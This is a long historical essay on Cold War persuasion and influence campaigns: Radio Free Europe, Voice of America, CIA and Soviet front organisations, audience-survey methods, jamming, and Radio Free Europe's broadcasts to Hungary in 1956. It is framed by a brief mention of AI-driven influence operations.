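# Cold War State Persuasion Campaigns and Their Lessons for AI-Driven Influence Operations

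## What the Cold War campaigns were and how to judge their effects

During the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies from the late 1940s until 1991, governments on both sides worked hard to change minds abroad. They ran radio stations in dozens of languages and paid, usually in secret, for magazines, student unions, congresses and books. A state persuasion campaign is a sustained effort, funded or directed by a government, to change what people in another country believe or do. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion that usually hides its origin, sponsor or coordination. The two overlap, but a persuasion campaign can also be open, as when a government radio station identifies itself on air.

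Researchers are rereading this record because of language models, AI systems that can write, translate and hold a conversation at very low cost. Governments already use them in influence operations. How far the old lessons carry over is disputed. In *Formative Battles*, Ward, Pierson and Beyer (2019) judged Cold War defences against disinformation "largely inapplicable" to the internet, where many more actors can publish without going through an editor. Their objection is about defences, so it leaves open how persuasion affected its audiences and what happened to sponsors who were found out.

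Much of the American money came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the foreign intelligence service that the United States created in 1947. The main organisations were these:

| Organisation | What it was | Dates | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of America | Official US station | From February 1942 | US government, openly |
| BBC external services | British broadcasts to foreign audiences | From 1932 | British government, openly |
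| Radio Moscow | Soviet broadcasts to foreign audiences | From 1929 | Soviet government, openly |
| Radio Free Europe | US-funded station for five countries of Eastern Europe | From July 1950 | CIA, secretly, until 1971; then Congress, openly |
| Radio Liberty | US-funded station for the Soviet Union | From March 1953 | As for Radio Free Europe |
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | Association of anti-communist intellectuals | From June 1950 | CIA, secretly, until 1966 |
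| US National Student Association | American student federation | CIA money from the early 1950s to 1967 | Largely the CIA, secretly |
| Information Research Department | Unit of the British Foreign Office | 1948 to 1977 | British government, secretly |
| World Peace Council | International peace organisation | From 1950 | Soviet Union, secretly |

### The radio stations

Sponsorship is open when the audience can know which government pays for or directs a message, and covert when it cannot. Voice of America is the clearest example of open sponsorship because its name identified the sponsor. It grew from 25 languages to 45 in the early 1950s, according to the Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, the report of a 2004 conference of scholars, former station staff, dissidents and communist-era officials. Radio Moscow broadcast abroad in about 80 languages, according to *Soviet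 Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017).

Broadcasters that were open about their government funding differed in how much the government controlled what they said. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Information Agency, Voice of America's parent body, put an officer in the VOA newsroom to clear all copy on Cuba before broadcast. The BBC kept more distance and tried not to appear to follow any government's line, including Britain's. Eugeniusz Smolar, who spoke about the BBC at the Hoover Institution conference, recalled that listeners in the Soviet bloc often tuned to the BBC to confirm what they had heard on Radio Free Europe. He also thought the BBC's detachment made it an ineffective agent of change.

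A surrogate broadcaster is a foreign-funded station that covers its listeners' own country as a free domestic station would. RFE/RL's *Our History* applies the term to both Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, and lists the first five target countries as Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania. Each country had its own service of exiled journalists, who broadcast news, religion, sport and music and spent much of their airtime on the failings of the local regime. Managers usually checked the political programmes after they had aired. Radio Liberty's announcers, whose salaries came from Washington, spoke of "our country" and "our homeland".

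Listeners could not know for certain who paid for Radio Free Europe. Private donations covered part of its costs, but the CIA secretly funded most of the operation, according to RFE/RL's *The Spirit Of Freedom*. The secrecy left the station free to be "bare-fisted and hard-hitting" where an official broadcaster had to mind diplomatic relations. Radio Liberty kept a lower profile, without the celebrity fund-raising, according to another Hoover Institution history. Secret funding did not always mean close control. Johnson's *Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty*, an annotated collection of declassified papers, summarises a 1949 agreement under which Radio Free Europe's parent committee was to be "autonomous … with due regard for the source of its funds". Who funds a station, who knows about the funding and who edits the broadcasts are separate matters, and a campaign can combine them in almost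 any way.

Soviet and East European governments responded by jamming the broadcasts, transmitting noise on a station's frequency so that nobody could hear it. The Soviet Union eventually built about 3,000 jamming transmitters against roughly 150 Western ones. It stopped jamming Voice of America and the BBC in 1963, when relations thawed, and started again in August 1968 as Soviet-led troops entered Czechoslovakia. It jammed Radio Liberty without a break until November 1988.

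### Covert sponsorship of culture

A front organisation looks independent, but a government secretly funds or steers it. Communists were using fronts by the 1920s, when Willi Münzenberg, a leader of the German Communist Party, built a series of them to harness Western sympathy for the Soviet cause. He called them "innocents' clubs". The Americans later copied the method knowingly. "The front organization concept is an old one," a CIA official wrote in early 1949, in a memorandum quoted in the history of covert subsidies that the CIA released in 2025. He was describing the National Committee for Free Europe, a New York body ostensibly run by private citizens but controlled by the CIA's covert action office. The committee launched Radio Free Europe in 1950.

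The Congress for Cultural Freedom began as a conference in West Berlin in June 1950 and went on to publish magazines, including the British monthly *Encounter*, and host dozens of meetings. It aimed to show that communism was an enemy of art and thought. Much of its credibility rested on people who did not know who was paying. Intelligence services call participants "witting" if they know who is behind an operation and "unwitting" if they do not. Michael Josselson, the Congress's administrative secretary, was witting. According to the CIA's own article *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*, the philosopher Sidney Hook and the novelist James T. Farrell were unwitting when the agency's covert action office paid their fares to a forerunner of the Berlin meeting, held in Paris in 1949.

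The National Student Association differed in that the CIA had not founded it. A small circle of officers and alumni who knew of the CIA's role dealt with the agency on behalf of members who did not, and the agency's money shifted the association towards anti-communist work abroad. Michael Warner's *Three Case Studies of the CIA's Covert Support of American Anti-Communist Groups* (1999), a historical study written for the agency's own staff, compares this to the uncertainty principle in physics, because secretly subsidising an existing organisation changes it. The students did not feel that the CIA controlled them, and some joked about who had co-opted whom.

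Britain's Information Research Department mainly supplied material. It collected facts about life in the Soviet Union and passed them covertly to embassies, political parties, journalists and the BBC, so an openly sponsored broadcaster could carry covertly supplied research. The British state now acknowledges what the unit did. Its archive catalogue, The National Archives' *Foreign Office and Foreign and Commonwealth Office*, says the files are worth keeping because they document "the use of covert propaganda". David Owen, foreign secretary when the department closed, later wrote that it had fallen out of step with a more open democracy, according to an essay in the Dublin Review of Books.

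The World Peace Council, which the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) calls the pre-eminent Soviet front, promoted Moscow's disarmament proposals and attacked those of the United States. Such fronts received their money through the KGB (the Soviet security service) and the Communist Party's International Department, according to a Federation of American Scientists profile of the KGB. Well-known Western artists, including Pablo Picasso, publicly supported the wider peace campaign at the start of the Korean War, and Cull and colleagues note that not all of its supporters knew that Moscow was organising it. By the mid-1970s the Western public had largely recognised Moscow's role, and the fronts struggled to recruit outside local communist parties.

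### Disclosure, exposure and "active measures"

A hidden sponsor can come to light through disclosure, when the sponsor identifies itself, or through exposure, when someone else reveals it. In February 1967, American newspapers and the magazine *Ramparts* exposed the CIA's payments to student groups, including the student association. The two radio stations' move to open funding by Congress was a disclosure, though a late one. A CIA chronology in the University of Maryland digital archive dates the end of the agency's payments to the stations to 30 June 1971 and the end of all other involvement to 30 March 1972.

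The 1967 affair also produced a norm, a shared rule of conduct that may or may not be law but whose violators face criticism or other consequences. The archivist David Langbart describes how President Lyndon Johnson accepted a committee's recommendation that no US agency should covertly fund American educational or private voluntary organisations.

"Active measures" is the Soviet term for open and secret influence work abroad, including fronts, forgeries and planted stories. In a typical case, the Soviet press printed the claim that American military laboratories had created the AIDS virus, and Soviet officials encouraged foreign media to repeat it. American definitions of the term differ. Godson (2017), a Georgetown University professor testifying to the Senate, included both overt and covert techniques, provided that one central authority coordinated them. The US State Department treated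 deception as the essential feature of active measures and distinguished them from ordinary propaganda, but conceded that an official news agency might keep repeating the content of a forgery after its exposure. A US government paper for foreign readers, in the Reagan Library's *Public Diplomacy 1981* (1981) folder, contrasted active measures with the "public diplomacy" of virtually all nations, such as press releases, open broadcasting and academic exchanges.

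That last contrast is too favourable to the side that drew it. The 1981 paper lists front organisations among the marks of Soviet practice, but the United States had one in the National Committee for Free Europe. The paper also lists disinformation, and Ward and colleagues describe how the United States planted stories in the Guatemalan and international press in 1954 to destabilise Guatemala's government. The two sides still differed, above all in how much of their material was false. Radio Free Europe depended on a reputation for accuracy, which a forged letter does not need, but a broadcaster can be accurate and still conceal who sponsors it.

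An older scheme sorts propaganda by how visible its source is. "White" propaganda comes from a known source, such as Voice of America or the Soviet news agency TASS. "Grey" propaganda comes through organizations that look independent, such as the World Peace Council, or Radio Free Europe when the CIA funded it. "Black" propaganda is attributed to a false source. In 1956, for example, Soviet-run radio stations posed as the voice of the Hungarian resistance to derail it. The scheme is useful because it applies to American, British and Soviet campaigns alike.

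### Four meanings of "it worked"

Sponsors tended to believe their operations worked. Warner found that successive CIA directors kept the subsidies going because they judged the benefits greater than the costs. In hindsight, Warner called the Congress for Cultural Freedom "undoubtedly" a success but thought the student operation's achievements were almost ephemeral. The case for the Congress is that it helped to refute the idea that art flourishes only under socialism, but this describes what the Congress argued more than what its readers came to think. Claims of success in this field often conflate four different things in this way.

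The weakest claim is that the message reached people. For radio, the usual measure is weekly reach, the share of a population that hears a station at least once in an average week, estimated from audience surveys. For a magazine the measure is circulation, and for a congress it is attendance. About 15,000 people cheered the closing rally of the Berlin conference in 1950. That figure shows reach but little else, because West Berliners had just lived through a Soviet blockade and hardly needed persuading.

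A campaign can also have an effect in a second sense, by changing beliefs. A survey of the audience is not enough to show this, because people choose what they listen to. Soviet citizens who learned from Western radio that their air force had shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 tended to distrust the official account. But the Hoover Institution report also shows that Soviet liberals listened far more than hardliners, and liberals might have distrusted the official account anyway. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a comparison group that differs only in exposure to the message. Random assignment provides one. A natural experiment, which relies on an accident such as terrain blocking a signal, provides a less perfect one. People may also listen often but trust very little of what they hear. Smolar recalled a maxim of Polish audiences in the 1960s: Radio Free Europe claims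 one thing, our own propaganda another, and my truth lies somewhere in between.

A third kind of effect is on behaviour, which can change even when beliefs do not. When East German workers rose in June 1953, RIAS, the American station in Berlin, sped up the demonstrations by spreading word of the Berlin strikes around the country. East Germany's own intelligence services conceded that the station had not incited the demonstrations. On that account, RIAS told people who were already angry that others were in the streets, and did not need to persuade them of anything. Researchers can find this kind of effect in police and party files that record what people did and when, or in statistical studies that compare votes or protests in places with good and bad reception.

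The last and most ambitious claim is that the target government changed course. Ross Johnson and Eugene Parta, who drew up the lessons of the 2004 conference, treat the huge sums that communist regimes spent on jamming as an indicator of the broadcasts' impact. The spending shows that those regimes feared the stations, but not that the fear was justified. Johnson and Parta were also hardly neutral, since they wrote of the stations as "we" and Parta had worked on Radio Liberty's audience research.

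The effect of the Soviet campaign of 1977 and 1978 against the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill by radiation more than by blast, is also hard to judge. The US paper in the Reagan Library folder, circulated in September 1981, held that the campaign "undoubtedly had some impact" on Western opinion and had complicated NATO's defence planning. It quoted a senior Hungarian communist who ranked the campaign among the most successful since the Second World War. US officials had reason to exaggerate to raise the alarm, as did the Hungarian to claim the credit, and the paper acknowledged that not all the opposition was Soviet-inspired. Minutes and memoranda showing which pressures ministers weighed, and whether they would have chosen differently without the campaign, could settle the question. By the time the paper circulated, the United States had decided to produce the weapon after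 all.

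## What audience surveys show about listening to Western radio

Radio Liberty could not send pollsters into the Soviet Union. For most of the Cold War, Soviet authorities would have treated audience research for a Western station as little short of espionage, according to *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta, 2007). Eugene Parta directed the station's research unit, Soviet Area Audience and Opinion Research (SAAOR), which instead interviewed Soviet citizens travelling in the West and projected their answers onto the population at home. The unit gathered more than 50,000 of these interviews between 1972 and 1990, and the other major Western stations also relied on its estimates.

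### Questioning travellers

At the Brussels World Fair of 1958, interviewers contacted more than 300 Soviet visitors and found 65 who listened to Radio Liberty, but this could not show how common listening was in the country as a whole. From 1970 the research unit hired independent institutes and gave them a standard questionnaire, but many travellers would not sit for an open interview. They usually moved in supervised groups, and many seemed to have been briefed on how to deal with strangers. According to Parta's *SAAOR Survey Methodology* (2007), interviewers therefore brought up the media in ordinary conversation and filled in the form afterwards.

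One interviewer, who worked in Copenhagen from 1981, contributed a short memoir to Parta's *Under the Radar*. The interviewer posed as a trading-office employee, a writer or a sailor who had defected, and carried a flask of whiskey to get people talking. A Communist Party member from Sverdlovsk, drunk in a Chinese restaurant, admitted to listening constantly to several Western stations, then asked, "Now what will happen to me?"

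These methods got answers that a visible questionnaire would not have, but faulty memory, drink and fear could distort the results. Interviewers could use the questionnaire openly only from the mid-1980s, when travellers had become less apprehensive. Radio Free Europe, which had its own research unit, had an easier time because East European travellers were less guarded and more representative of the population at home.

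### From the sample to the population

Soviet travellers were more often male, urban, educated and middle-aged than Soviet adults in general. About a quarter of those interviewed belonged to the Communist Party, compared with 9% of adults. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the development of a computer simulation to correct for such differences. Its core step was to measure listening in each group, then weight the group by its share of the population instead of its share of the sample.

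Take an invented country in which 20% of adults are urban and educated, and suppose that interviewers have questioned 1,000 of its travellers:

| Group | Share of all adults | Travellers interviewed | Of these, listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and educated | 20% | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Everyone else | 80% | 200 | 20 (10%) |

In the raw sample, 340 of 1,000 people listen, or 34%. But urban, educated people make up four-fifths of the sample and only a fifth of the country, and 40% of them listen, compared with 10% of everyone else. Weighting each group by its true share of the population gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, less than half the raw figure.

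Reweighting works only if the travellers in each group listen as much as the people in that group who stay home. Suppose that the government lets only loyal citizens travel, that half of each group is disloyal, and that disloyal people listen twice as much as loyal ones. The true rates are then 60% and 15%, or 24% for the country as a whole. The reweighted estimate misses a third of the audience, and interviewing another 10,000 travellers would not help, because they would all be loyal too. The estimate can also be too high. If travellers are unusually curious about the outside world, and people in each group who stay home listen half as much, the true figure is about 8%, even though the sample is the same.

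Parta acknowledged that although the simulation could correct for age or education, there was "no real way" to correct for the Soviet state's screening of travellers for loyalty.

The real model used much finer groups. It sorted adults into 240 cells by age, sex, education, region, and urban or rural residence, according to Parta's *The MIT Mass Media Computer Simulation Methodology* (2007). Adding party membership later doubled the number to 480, so the 2,256 interviews of 1977–78 averaged fewer than five per cell.

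The published Soviet census did not give the size of every cell either. The team filled the gaps with a procedure now usually called iterative proportional fitting, based on a suggestion by the Harvard statistician Frederick Mosteller. The analyst enters a best guess for a cell, and the computer scales the rows and columns of the table in turn until they agree with the known totals. In Parta's worked example, half of a population is male and 40% have secondary schooling. If sex and schooling were unrelated, 20% of the population would be men with secondary schooling. An analyst who has reason to think the share is lower enters 10%, and the procedure gives about 16%, which fits the known totals but still depends partly on the guess.

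The team used a similar inference to estimate listening in demographic groups with few respondents. For less educated people in a particular region, for example, it took the listening rate among educated people there and adjusted it by the ratio of the two groups' rates in the whole sample.

Ordinary margins of error do not apply to such estimates, so the team checked how much a result would change if it had misclassified one respondent. Results for elderly, uneducated women in villages could change a lot, because each woman interviewed represented so many others. The estimates were most stable for educated, middle-aged men in cities. From 1986 the unit also tracked a "core audience" of educated urban adults, who made up about a quarter of the adult population and listened at roughly twice the national rate.

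### How many Soviet citizens listened

The simulation's first results, from about 2,000 interviews in 1970–72, put Voice of America's weekly reach at 23% of Soviet adults. Later estimates were lower, possibly because the samples had become more varied. The table gives weekly reach from Parta (2007), in *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*:

| | 1973–74 | 1975–76 | 1977–78 | 1979–80 | 1980s, until November 1988 |
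|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of America | 19% | 19% | 15% | 15% | About 15% |
| BBC | 11% | 8% | 7% | 8% | 5–10% |
| Radio Liberty | 9% | 6% | 4% | 7% | 7%, rising to 10% |
| Deutsche Welle (West German) | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | About 5%, falling after 1986 |
| Interviews | 2,438 | 2,804 | 2,256 | 2,431 | Over 5,000 a year by the late 1980s |

Many people heard more than one station, so the columns do not add up to the total audience. Weekly reach for all Western stations together stayed near 25%, or roughly 50 million adults, through most of the 1980s. The main exception was a fall from 25.6% in 1985 to 18.9% in 1986. Jamming had not changed, but Soviet media were becoming livelier under glasnost, the policy of greater openness that Mikhail Gorbachev introduced after becoming Soviet leader in 1985. The Western stations lost about a quarter of their weekly audience, apparently to better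 domestic competition.

### What jamming did

The Soviet Union resumed jamming Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle in August 1980, after a pause that began in 1973. (Parta elsewhere dates the resumption to 1981.) In a SAAOR study a few years later, 51% of listeners said they tuned in less often than before, and they also listened for shorter stretches. Yet by 1984 weekly reach was back at its 1980 level. Both findings can be true because someone who hears one bulletin a week counts toward weekly reach the same as someone who listens every night.

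About 25% of Soviet adults heard a Western station in a typical week in both 1980 and 1989, but weekly listeners tuned in on more days in 1989. In 1980, while only Radio Liberty was being jammed, about 8% of adults listened on a typical day. Over seven days, that comes to 56 days of listening per hundred adults, or about 2.2 days for each of the 25 weekly listeners. In 1989, with no jamming at all, daily reach was half as high again, at about 12%, or 3.4 days per weekly listener. The end of jamming can explain only part of this increase, since the upheavals of 1989 gave people more reason to tune in.

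Radio Liberty's weekly reach rose from 10% in 1988, when the Soviet Union was still jamming it, to 16.8% in the second half of 1989, and it overtook Voice of America as the most widely heard Western station. But the total audience for Western radio grew only slightly, and Radio Liberty drew most of its new listeners away from other Western stations. People who had never heard it before made up only about 16% of its 1989 audience, so much of the rise must have come from occasional listeners who began tuning in every week. Some of the rise may also have come from travellers being more willing to admit that they listened. They had good reason to hide it while Soviet media attacked the station as an enemy, but by 1989 they had less to fear.

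This evidence suggests that jamming made people listen for less time and led them to choose whichever station they could hear. It was much less effective at stopping them from listening to Western radio altogether, even though the Soviet Union spent more on jamming than the West spent on broadcasting.

### Radio Free Europe's audiences

Radio Free Europe reached a far larger share of people in the countries it broadcast to. Ted Lipien, a former head of Voice of America's Polish service, reports in *Radio Free Europe's 10th anniversary* that Radio Free Europe's weekly reach in Poland was 50% in 1969, jumped to 80% in 1971 during strikes and demonstrations, and then ran between 40% and 50% for the rest of the decade. Voice of America reached between 10% and 20% of Poles in the 1970s. Radio Free Europe was also well ahead in Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, but in Czechoslovakia Voice of America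 had slightly more listeners from 1984.

Poland's state polling centre, OBOP, secretly reported to the communist leadership that Radio Free Europe's audience had grown from about 20% of adults in 1976 to 31% in 1979. After the independent trade union Solidarity emerged, OBOP recorded 48% in 1980, 53% in 1981 and 49% in 1982, according to the Hoover Institution report on the 2004 conference. The 1976 figure is only about half of what Radio Free Europe was finding among travellers. The two may have measured listening differently, and Poles had reason to be careful with a state pollster. Under martial law, OBOP also recalculated its results to make the audience look smaller, evidently to please its superiors.

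Both sets of figures rise sharply in a crisis. Eugeniusz Smolar, who spoke about the BBC at the conference, pointed out that listening to Radio Free Europe fell significantly between crises. A figure from 1971 or 1981 is therefore a poor guide to ordinary listening.

### How far to trust the figures

The stations that paid for this research needed large audiences. In *Under the Radar*, Parta recalls that Radio Liberty survived several attacks from officials and members of Congress because his unit could show that people were listening. One safeguard was that the interviewers did not know that any particular station had a special interest in the answers. Another was that the unit discarded data from any interviewing site that clashed with the rest. This second check could show that travellers interviewed in Copenhagen resembled those interviewed in Paris, but not that either group resembled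 people at home in the Soviet Union. Perhaps the best evidence of good faith is that for years the results were unflattering to Radio Liberty, which had commissioned them. In 1977–78 they ranked it last of the four main broadcasters.

Soviet researchers were also studying this audience. Elena Bashkirova, formerly of the Institute of Sociology at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, presented their results at the 2004 conference. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the institute surveyed a quota sample of 6,365 people in six large cities and found that 27% listened to Western radio every week. Parta (2007), in *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives*, compares this with his own estimates of 20% for 1979, 25.7% for 1980 and 24.7% for 1981. The stations also ranked in a similar order, with Voice of America first and the BBC second.

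The two figures match less closely than they appear to, because the Soviet figure covers city dwellers and Parta's covers the whole country. Since people in cities listened more, his method would presumably have given a figure well above 27% for the same six cities. Either the travellers overstated urban listening or some of the Soviet institute's respondents did not admit to listening. Still, two organisations on opposite sides of the Cold War, with opposite reasons to misjudge the audience, both found that it numbered in the tens of millions.

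The surveys differed on why people listened. In the Soviet survey, 69% named music and entertainment as a motive, compared with about 20% of Parta's travellers. The Soviet researchers also found many more occasional listeners, and 44% of their audience was between 16 and 24. Parta's explanation is that the few young people who travelled abroad were unusually interested in news. As in the invented example, the simulation could give young people their proper weight but could not correct for differences between young travellers and other young people. This error matters for claims about persuasion because a teenager who tunes in for rock music counts towards weekly reach as much as an engineer who wants the news.

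Of the Soviet respondents, 37% said they believed Western broadcasts fully or partly, 32% said they did not, and 31% gave no opinion. These figures include people who never listened. The Soviet researchers doubted the result because they had expected much less trust.

From 1990, Western organisations could check the traveller estimates against surveys they commissioned inside the Soviet Union. Parta's *Data Validation* (2007) reports that 29% of adults had heard Western radio in the past year by the traveller method, and 30% and 33% in two internal surveys. The estimates for Radio Liberty, the sponsor's own station, agreed less closely, at 19.1% among travellers and 13% and 14.2% inside the country. The traveller estimate for Radio Liberty was also higher in Leningrad, at 24% against 20% in a later local survey. In the Baltic states, the weekly figures for the merged RFE/RL were 18.6% among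 travellers and 14% in the internal survey. Among students in Vilnius, however, the two methods differed by only one point. Dates and populations did not match exactly, and Parta suspected that some people were still afraid to admit to hearing Radio Liberty.

Graham Mytton, who ran audience research at the BBC World Service, concluded that the traveller surveys had been "remarkably accurate". He also cautioned that the surveys Parta compared covered different populations, and his department had worked closely with the American researchers. The historian Anna Grutza (2024), reviewing Parta's memoir in *An insider's view of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty*, was more sceptical of a method that relied on privileged citizens. Grutza also noted that the book contains little about the CIA or about which other American agencies used the data.

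The historian Ioana Macrea-Toma examines the purpose of the surveys in *More than "Soul Catchers"* (2024). By 1989 Radio Free Europe had concluded that 53% of adults in Eastern Europe listened to it, and historians from the region have used such findings to argue that Western broadcasts contributed to the fall of communism. Macrea-Toma argues that the surveys also helped Western institutions define Eastern Europe's problems and influenced how people there thought about their choices. Her archive's summary, Blinken OSA Archivum's *Ioana Macrea-Toma's article in the Journal of Cold War Studies* (2024), places the survey work somewhere between data collection and intelligence gathering. It adds that the analysts, who thought in terms of civil liberties, had trouble understanding audiences that also valued social and economic equality. Macrea-Toma does not dismiss the data as propaganda, and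 neither do the studies comparing it with Soviet surveys. Her argument is more about the opinions researchers attributed to listeners than about the size of the audience.

Western radio's effect on political opinions is especially easy to overstate, because Soviet liberals were also the keenest listeners. The surveys recorded each traveller's listening and opinions in a single conversation, so they cannot establish which came first. Parta (2007) warned in *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* that high correlations "are not proof of causality". He thought it entirely possible that before glasnost the broadcasts did little more than reinforce the views of the one urban adult in eight who was already highly critical of the Soviet system. But he thought the stations mattered to the 30% of urban adults he classed as moderates, who might never have begun to question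 the official account without another source.

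## What the archives of governments and stations show

Government files show how officials reacted to foreign radio, which surveys of how many people listened cannot do. After 1989, historians gained access to party, police and censorship records in much of Eastern Europe, and they presented many of these records at the Hoover Institution's 2004 conference at Stanford. The records establish that communist governments took foreign radio seriously. The stations' archives document one case, Hungary in 1956, in which broadcasts probably misled the people they were meant to help.

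### The price of jamming

A shortwave signal reflects off the upper atmosphere and comes down far away, so a transmitter on the Spanish coast could reach Moscow. This also made jamming difficult. In a technical paper in the University of Maryland digital archive, Soviet officials calculated that shortwave jammers inside Poland would be audible only outside Poland. Local transmitters could drown out a station at close range, but covering the whole country would have taken several hundred sites and a large trained staff, and the officials advised against it.

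In 1987 British experts estimated that Soviet jamming cost $1.2 billion a year, more than all Western governments together spent on the broadcasts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jamming Elsewhere*. This was an outside estimate, and a broadcasters' association, AIB (2020), calls the comparison "the theory". Even if the comparison is right, jamming cost more partly because a jammer had to cover city by city what a broadcaster could reach from one site. Soviet leaders kept paying for jamming for about forty years, which is better evidence of how much they cared.

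Soviet bloc governments kept paying for jamming even though its results were patchy. The KGB's *On the State of Jamming anti-Soviet Radio Programs of Foreign Radio Stations* (1959) listed times and frequencies at which Western stations came through clearly in various Soviet cities. In Czechoslovakia, by contrast, the historian Oldřich Tůma found that jamming kept Radio Free Europe from playing the role it had elsewhere, and Voice of America, which the authorities seldom jammed, took its place.

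### Punishing listeners and reading the transcripts

In the early 1950s Polish authorities often sentenced people caught listening to Radio Free Europe, or repeating what they had heard, to several months of hard labour. Soviet law did not forbid listening, according to Peter Zvagulis, a former director of RFE/RL's Latvian service, but it punished spreading "anti-Soviet propaganda". Romania went furthest. From June 1980 its secret police, the Securitate, ran a unit called "Ether" that watched radio listeners in every municipality. By the end of the decade the unit was also investigating people who might intend to listen.

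The Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had ordered the death of Noel Bernard, the director of Radio Free Europe's Romanian service. Nestor Ratesh, who later directed the service, told a conference that Bernard's intelligence file seemed to indicate that his death was deliberate.

Soviet newspapers may have published thousands of articles attacking the stations, and Parta suspects that these also advertised them. Meanwhile, communist leaders were reading the broadcasts themselves. Polish party leaders received daily transcripts of Radio Free Europe, which Władysław Gomułka and Wojciech Jaruzelski studied for news of their own country. Romania's Securitate sometimes presented the station's reports to Ceaușescu as secret intelligence.

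The political scientist Jane Curry interviewed forty senior Polish communists and found that Radio Free Europe's broadcasts affected government decisions. Leaders sometimes made a decision just to prove one of the station's predictions wrong. Rivals who knew this leaked pending decisions to the station in order to block them. But worry about the station did not change what the party did in major crises, such as the imposition of martial law in 1981.

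Official alarm and the spending on jamming do not prove that the broadcasts worked. Some of the alarm may have been politically useful. Zvagulis argued that Western radio gave Soviet leaders a scapegoat for their failure to create the "new Soviet man".

### How Soviet media responded

Soviet leaders also tried to compete. Radio Mayak, a domestic station founded in 1964, combined frequent news with popular music on a broadly Western model, and its signal was also used for jamming. In July 1965 the party journal *Kommunist* warned against rashly assuming that foreign propaganda was failing. A magazine founded in 1966 rebutted Western broadcasts, and the television news programme *Vremya* began on 1 January 1968 with a more modern approach to current events. In 1987 Soviet television became faster and livelier.

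Parta sees Western competition as one of several causes of these reforms. The *Kommunist* article supports this, but it appeared a year after Mayak went on air. Soviet research from the period is also mixed. Maury Lisann, an American researcher whom Parta quotes, concluded from published Soviet data that 30% to 50% of the population thought Soviet broadcasting responded inadequately to foreign reports. But Elena Bashkirova told the conference that the first Soviet studies, in the 1960s, found no serious competition from Western radio, and that researchers changed their minds only in the 1970s. The minutes of the decisions to create Mayak and *Vremya* would show how much foreign radio influenced those decisions.

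It is easier to show that the Soviet media lost trust by withholding news. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech that party cells discussed but newspapers did not report. The historian Amir Weiner studied KGB interrogations from the Soviet Union's western borderlands, which record people's anger at having to learn of the speech from foreign radio. Thirty years later, Soviet media said nothing about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for two days. Johnson and Parta's *Cold War International Broadcasting* reports a survey in which 36% of Soviet respondents had first heard of the accident from Western radio and 28% from Soviet television.

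By the time state television improved in 1987, most Western stations were free of jamming, so people could easily check a slow or evasive bulletin against foreign broadcasts. Viewers gained from the competition even if they never tuned in to a foreign station. But the reforms were also meant to serve the state, since more credible television would persuade people more effectively.

### Hungary, 1956

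On 23 October 1956 students in Budapest demonstrated for reform. Security police fired on the crowd, Soviet troops entered the city, and the protest became an armed national revolt. Imre Nagy, a reform-minded communist who became prime minister, at first condemned the insurgents. He then accepted a multi-party system and, on 1 November, declared Hungary neutral. Soviet forces attacked on 4 November and crushed the revolt, which left thousands dead.

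Radio Free Europe broadcast to Hungary almost around the clock. Its policy handbook had warned since 1951 against promising Western intervention, and a directive of September 1952 told staff not to use American campaign speeches about "liberation" to encourage active resistance. After Soviet forces put down the 1956 uprising, critics accused the station of ignoring its own rules and sending Hungarians to their deaths.

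William Griffith, the station's policy adviser in Munich, graded 308 programmes broadcast between 23 October and 23 November, about 70% of its non-news output in Hungarian. He gave 171 an A or B, 81 a C, and 56 a D or F. He found few outright breaches of policy but too much rhetoric and emotion. Senior editors, whose job was to set the standard, received the worst grades.

Johnson (2006), in *Setting the Record Straight*, identifies four programmes that clearly broke the rules. Three gave tactical military advice, including one on 30 October that described how to make a Molotov cocktail. The fourth went out on 4 November, after the Soviet attack had begun. It summarised a London newspaper article predicting that pressure on the United States to send military help would become "inevitable". The editor, Zoltán Thury, added that in Western capitals "a practical manifestation of Western sympathy"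 was expected at any hour.

Johnson concludes that no programme told Hungarians to keep fighting the Soviet army, which seems too generous to the station. A commentary on 1 November told them to keep their weapons, another on 4 November declared that Hungary was at war, and instructions for a petrol bomb are hard to take as anything but encouragement. Johnson accepts that listeners could easily have understood the broadcasts that way. Byrne (2002) is harsher, writing in the introduction to a collection of declassified documents that the station encouraged rebels to believe that Western support was imminent.

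The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Public Diplomacy Fall Speaker Series* reports an event at which the historian Michael Nelson said that Radio Free Europe "got it very badly wrong" while the BBC and Voice of America were "impeccable". His criticism of Radio Free Europe has better support than his praise of the other two stations because, as Johnson noted in 2006, nobody had reviewed those stations' Hungarian programmes in comparable detail.

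Many of those who cleared the station had ties to it. Griffith reviewed broadcasts he had helped to guide, and Johnson is a former director of Radio Free Europe, though he had no connection with it in 1956. The CIA, which funded the station, also reviewed the broadcasts. In *Review of Radio Free Europe Hungarian Broadcasts*, CIA official Cord Meyer (1956) told the agency's director that they had neither incited revolution nor promised military intervention. Others can now check these conclusions because Hungary's national library has put the recordings and transcripts online, according to RFE/RL's *RFE and the Hungarian Revolution*.

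#### What remains disputed

The claim that the West started the revolt has the least support. It was a staple of propaganda under János Kádár, whom the Soviet Union installed in Nagy's place. Mink (2024) writes in *Radio Free Europe in 1956, as Hungarian Refugees Remembered* that nobody has ever proved it and that the revolution caught the West unprepared.

The historian Johanna Granville argues that the broadcasts probably helped bring on the Soviet attack. Johnson replies that she matches the dates of broadcasts and Soviet decisions without showing that one caused the other. Soviet documents record other reasons for the invasion. According to Byrne, Soviet leaders feared the end of communist rule in Hungary and unrest in neighbouring countries, and they did not want to look weak after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt.

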